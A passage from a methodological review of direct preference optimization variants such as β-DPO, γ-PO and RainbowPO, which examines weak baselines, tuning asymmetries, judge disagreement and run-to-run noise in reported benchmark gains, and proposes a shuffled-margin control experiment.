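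Data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Zhao and colleagues also ranked their pairs with ArmoRM, and their one-epoch DPO run scored almost nine points below the one in the γ-PO paper. Training for three epochs raised their score to 41.9%, and further tuning raised it to 43.7%. Together, these changes raised the DPO baseline by 5.7 points with the same loss, dataset and evaluation setup, compared with β-DPO's original gain of 2.9 points on this model. β-DPO's final score of 43.4% is also below the plain DPO scores in three rows of the table.

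Differences in evaluation largely cancel when researchers train and test both methods themselves, but not when they copy the baseline from an earlier paper, as Lee and colleagues did for ε-DPO. ε-DPO's 6.1-point lead over DPO on Llama 3 is about as large as the range of scores for the untrained model.

Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct show the same problem in a smaller set of papers. Wu and colleagues say that all their settings match Meng and colleagues', but their DPO model scored 21.0% and Meng and colleagues' scored 26.8%. β-DPO scored 23.6%, which is higher than Wu and colleagues' DPO model but still 3.2 points below Meng and colleagues'. In the γ-PO paper, DPO raised Mistral's score from 21.3% to only 22.5%, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 9.7 points for the same loss elsewhere. Such a weak baseline makes it much easier for another method to look good.

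### β-DPO in later papers

The most extensive rerun of β-DPO is by Sun and colleagues, who retrained it on four models. The two papers share three authors, including β-DPO's first author, so the rerun is not independent. Sun and colleagues also tested γ-PO on top of DPO, and robust DPO (rDPO), which assumes every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

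| Starting model | DPO | β-DPO | rDPO | γ-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 46.8% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 22.5% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | 67.8% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (7B) | 32.3% | 32.4% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Average gain over DPO | – | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

β-DPO is ahead of DPO on all four models, but its gains have shrunk. On Llama 3 the lead fell from 2.9 points in the original paper to 1.4, and on Mistral from 2.6 to 0.8. On the raw win rate the average gain is 0.35 points, with a small loss on Qwen2.5. DPO and β-DPO have the same average score on MT-Bench.

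Sun and colleagues list a standard error of 1.48 points beside the Llama 3 results. This is probably the error of the raw win rate, because Zhao and colleagues report errors of about 1.5 points for the raw rate and 0.8 for the length-controlled rate. If each length-controlled score has an error of 0.8, the difference between two independent scores has an error of 1.1. The lead of 1.4 is slightly more than one standard error, and the other three leads are less than one standard error. The real error on the difference should be somewhat smaller because both models answer the same 805 questions. However, none of these figures includes the variation between training runs.

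β-DPO does better on Arena-Hard, where it gained 3.7 points over DPO on Llama 3 and 6.7 on Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 result is weak evidence for adapting beta, however, because rDPO gained 10.9 points there and γ-PO gained 14.1. One likely reason that three quite different changes all produced large gains is that the DPO run they share as a baseline was poor.

The rDPO column is the most useful part of the rerun because rDPO makes the same correction for every pair. On average, rDPO gained more than β-DPO and about 60% as much as γ-PO. With SimPO as the base loss on Qwen2.5, rDPO raised the result from 33.3% to 38.8%, and γ-PO raised it to 39.0%. With DPO as the base loss, varying the margin showed a clear advantage only on Gemma 2.

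It is also unclear how well Sun and colleagues tuned β-DPO. They list betas of 2.5 and 10 for it, which suit SimPO's per-token rewards but are at least 25 times the largest beta they tried for DPO. The largest α they list is 0.2, whereas Wu and colleagues found the best results between 0.6 and 1. If M has a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, an α of 0.2 with batches of 128 pairs changes beta by about 3.5% in a typical batch, so the rerun may have tested little more than β-DPO's filter.

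Other papers provide less evidence about β-DPO than their tables appear to. The ε-DPO comparison reuses β-DPO's original scores, and AMaPO's main results include α-DPO but not β-DPO. Rho trained β-DPO as a baseline for MADPO, but may have used the differently scaled rule described earlier. The reruns therefore support at most a small positive effect, and they cannot show whether the changing beta causes it.

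### RainbowPO's test of margins

Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own method, but it did not depend on whether a constant margin helps, so their test of one is closer to independent. They trained each variant for three epochs and scored it with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. The table shows the change in points when they added one component to DPO, or to DPO with length normalisation.

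| Component added | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin | −0.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Constant margin, after length normalisation | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | −0.9 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Contextual scaling, after length normalisation | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
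| Length normalisation | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Zhao and colleagues found that adding the same margin to every pair did not help DPO, and the score fell steadily as they increased the margin. Their search put the margin at some disadvantage, because they kept beta at the value that was best without one. But Meng and colleagues had also found no gain when they added SimPO's constant margin to DPO.

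They did not test a margin like ODPO's, which increases with preference strength. They did test contextual scaling, taken from MallowsPO, which multiplies beta by a factor for each pair. The factor is larger when the reference model is more certain about the next tokens in the two responses. This is in effect a per-pair beta, but it depends on how predictable the text is rather than on how much better one response is.

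On its own, contextual scaling changed the average by less than half a point. Adding it after all the paper's other improvements raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.1 points as judged by GPT-4 and by 0.6 as judged by Llama, and raised the average over all four measures by 1.4. A per-pair beta could work better in combination with other changes, but a single run per setting is weak evidence of that.

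RainbowPO also includes a margin that differs between pairs. This margin is a weighted average of SimPO's constant margin and the per-token version of the reference-model gap already in DPO, and the developer tunes the weight. Adding it to length-normalised DPO raised the four-measure average by 1.6 points. But removing it from the finished method lowered GPT-4's two scores by 1.1 and 0.4 points and raised Llama's two scores by 0.7 each, so the average barely changed. After one epoch, the finished method scored 48.1% and SimPO scored 48.0%.

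Extra tuning of plain DPO raised the same four-measure average by 1.5 points, nearly as much as length normalisation did and far more than either the margin or contextual scaling did alone.

### Where a gain can come from besides the rule

A new method usually has more settings than DPO, so its score benefits more from luck when developers choose the best run on the benchmark itself. Sun and colleagues list three betas for DPO and 24 combinations of settings for β-DPO, each to be combined with up to five learning rates. If they ran everything on the list, they tried 15 configurations for DPO and 120 for β-DPO. If all these configurations were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.8 points, the best of 120 would beat the best of 15 by about 0.7 points, which is slightly more than β-DPO's average lead of 0.6 points over DPO.

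*AdaDPO* searches an equal grid of 16 settings for each method. AdaDPO had the larger difference between length-controlled and raw win rate in 14 of the 16 settings, which fits its tendency towards shorter answers. The paper is testing its own method, and it fixed AdaDPO's cap separately, but the result is hard to attribute to a poorly tuned baseline.

A method's use of extra information is harder to see in a results table than extra tuning. β-DPO discards a fifth of each batch, and on the smallest Pythia model that filter alone produced most of the gain. MADPO uses a reward model that DPO does not. To credit the loss for such gains, developers would have to compare it with DPO using the same filter, or using the same reward model to relabel or drop pairs. SimPO gained nine points from better-ranked data, which shows how much a reward model can contribute without any change to the loss.

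Relying on one judge is risky, even a strong one. GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human evaluators about 68.5% of the time and Llama-3-70B about 67.5%, according to Zhao and colleagues, so neither is clearly more reliable. When they added six components to DPO one at a time, the length-controlled win rate rose under one judge and fell under the other for four of them. With the mixed margin, it fell 1.7 points under GPT-4 and rose 2.9 under Llama. The judges agreed on the direction in all five tests that started from length-normalised DPO. A change of one or two points measured by GPT-4 alone could therefore reflect that judge's bias.

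Most of the chat results discussed here also rest on one training run per setting. The standard error in an AlpacaEval table measures variation from the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that error bars accompany the main results, but the tables have none. If we assume a standard deviation of one point between runs, detecting a true gain of 1.5 points with 80% power takes about seven runs per method, and detecting a gain of 0.6 points takes more than 40.

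Results also vary between starting models, which more runs on a single model would not reveal. Deng and colleagues tested four simplified versions of AMaPO. All four had a lower length-controlled win rate than the full method on Llama-3-Base, but three of them had a higher one on Llama-3-Instruct. If they had tested only the Instruct model, they would probably have concluded that most of the method's parts are harmful.

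Finally, AdaDPO's multiplier, a positive margin and a falling beta can all change how fast the model learns as well as which pairs it learns from. Adam removes a constant change in scale, but not a change in how the updates are spread over the run or between the two responses. Even small adjustments of this kind can affect results. Zhao and colleagues raised the average of their four measures by 1.1 points by changing only the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method, as *AdaDPO* did, reduces this problem. Comparing models at the same KL divergence from the reference model also helps, since a method that merely trains faster should then lose its advantage.

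### Shuffling the margins

A shuffled control would show whether a rule gives the right margin to the right pair, which none of these precautions does. At each step, the developer computes the margins as the method prescribes, then randomly shuffles them among the pairs in the batch before computing the loss. The margins keep the same average and spread, but a pair's margin is no longer related to its own preference strength.

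Four kinds of run are enough to separate the possible causes:

| Run | Average margin | Spread of margins | Margin matches the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | Its own | None | No |
| Constant margin at the rule's average | Same as the rule | None | No |
| Shuffled margins | Same as the rule | Same as the rule | No |
| Adaptive rule | Same as the rule | Same as the rule | Yes |

If a constant margin does as well as the adaptive rule, the gain comes only from finding a better constant. This may be true of γ-PO on Mistral, where the margins are almost equal. If the shuffled run beats the constant but only matches the adaptive rule, variation helps for some reason unrelated to preference strength, perhaps by acting as noise that limits overfitting. The results support the explanation given in these papers only if the adaptive rule beats the shuffled run.

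The existing experiment closest to this control is the *AlphaDPO* ablation described earlier, in which reversing the sign of a reference-model margin left the score unchanged. The ablation tested only one component of the method, in one setup.

Shuffling the margins among pairs changes the gradients, even though the margins themselves stay the same. In the three-pair batch used earlier, AMaPO assigns margins of 5.05, 2.37 and 0 to pairs with reward differences of −1, 0.5 and 3. Averaged over all possible assignments of those margins, the total gradient is 8% larger than under AMaPO's assignment, and the best-separated pair's share of it rises from about 2% to 21%. The control is meant to change the shares, but it also changes the total, so the shuffled run needs its own learning-rate search.

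When the margins depend on the model in training, those in the shuffled run can also become different from those in the adaptive run, because the two models learn differently. A developer can avoid this by saving the margins from the adaptive run and reusing them, shuffled, at the same steps. ODPO is simpler to test because its scores are fixed, so shuffling the offsets once across the whole dataset before training is enough.

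β-DPO needs a different version, because all pairs in a batch share one beta. Here the developer would save the sequence of betas and replay it in random order within blocks of, say, 50 steps. This keeps any slow trend in beta while breaking the link between a batch and its own value. Both runs must use the same filter, or the comparison will measure the filter again.

The compute required is moderate by the standards of this literature. Four kinds of run with seven seeds each would make 28 training runs, four fewer than *AdaDPO* used for its grid. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO in 4 hours 54 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 28 runs would take roughly 550 GPU-hours, not counting any search over settings.
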